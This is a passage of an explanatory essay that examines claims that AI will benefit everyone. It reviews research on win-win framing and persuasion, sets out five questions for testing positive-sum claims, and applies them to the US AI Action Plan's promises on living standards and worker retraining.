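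These figures don't give the odds for AI, or even for conservation in general, because researchers may prefer to study places where people disagree. But a data centre that draws on a town's water supply has all three warning signs. Howe and colleagues also found no set of conditions that reliably produced a win-win. They concluded that planners were more likely to achieve a win-win by working out why trade-offs arise than by aiming for one from the start.

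### Naming gains and losses together

A speaker can describe what everyone might gain and still say who is likely to lose. If A hears that the total will rise to 150, that its own share will fall to 45, and that B has signed a promise to pay it 10, nothing is hidden. The critics' evidence is mostly about talk that leaves out who loses and whether they will be compensated. Leaving out the total gain would also be misleading, since A might then reject a deal that would raise its share to 55 after B's payment.

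Several of the critics accept this. Saguy and colleagues recommend meetings that address both what groups share and the unfairness between them, according to the Association for Psychological Science. That would suit the weaker groups in the earlier experiment, who wanted to discuss both. Dovidio and colleagues add that members of a powerful group want others to accept them as moral, while members of a weaker group want respect and influence. A message that only condemns the powerful group may make its members defensive, and one that only praises cooperation does not offer the weaker group the respect or influence it wants.

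Some experiments support doing both. Reimer and Sengupta cite a 2013 study by Julia Becker and colleagues in which friendly contact made disadvantaged people more willing to take collective action if the advantaged person called the inequality illegitimate. A 2016 study by Lisa Droogendyk and colleagues found a similar effect when the advantaged person expressed support for change. Friendliness therefore doesn't have to make people passive. But these results also give a company that wants fewer protests a reason to avoid mentioning inequality, since people who hear about it may demand more.

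Admitting losses can also make a speaker more convincing. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined many experiments on persuasion and found that messages that raised and answered opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Mentioning the arguments without answering them gave no advantage. So a government that admits some people will lose their jobs to AI would be more convincing if it also said how it would help them. But a persuasive answer can be false, so listeners still need a way to check it.

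### Five questions for a positive-sum claim

People can check a claim that AI will benefit everyone by asking five questions.

1. **Better than what baseline?** The speaker may be comparing the future with today, with a world without advanced AI, or with one in which a rival builds it first.
2. **Better for whom?** A claim about "everyone" may cover only one country's citizens or one company's customers, and only some of the things they care about.
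3. **On average or for each?** If nine households each gain $10,000 and a tenth loses $40,000, the average household gains $5,000.
4. **Is compensation promised or binding?** A person with a legal right to payment can go to court if it doesn't arrive. A person who has only heard a promise can't.
5. **Who decides?** People who bear the losses may be able to refuse the change, negotiate its terms or only comment on it. Someone also has to judge whether the gains have arrived.

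The US government's AI Action Plan is a useful test because it makes the unusually broad claim that breakthroughs made possible by AI will "increase the standard of living for all Americans". It also says that AI will improve lives by complementing people's work instead of replacing it.

The claim about living standards seems to compare the future with today. But much of the plan compares it with a future in which China leads in AI, since the government warns that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". An American who loses her job to AI might be better off than she would be if China had those benefits, but she probably isn't better off than she is today. The government can defend its policy as better than a Chinese lead while making a promise that sounds like an improvement on today.

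The US government is clearer about who should benefit. It puts Americans first, then countries that join an American alliance and buy American AI. Those countries would get the technology but depend on the United States for it. China, as the rival in the race, isn't among the intended winners.

"All Americans" suggests a gain for each person, not just on average. Yet the government also recommends retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, so it accepts that AI will replace some people's work. Retraining could leave many of them better off. But a 55-year-old who retrains for a job that pays half as much would be worse off, and the claim about all Americans would then be false even if average incomes had doubled.

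The plan gives displaced workers no right to retraining or to their former income. It only recommends that the Department of Labor pay for rapid retraining from discretionary funds where these are available. Pennsylvania's requirements for data-centre developers are binding, so they protect residents better on the narrower matters they cover. Congress could similarly give workers displaced by AI a legal right to a fixed share of their lost wages.

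The federal government and the companies would make most of the decisions. Under the plan, federal agencies would consider limiting AI funding to states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective, and data centres would get environmental permits faster. These measures might speed up the benefits, but they would make it harder for states and residents to object if the losses fell on them. The plan also does not name an independent body to judge whether living standards have risen for all Americans.
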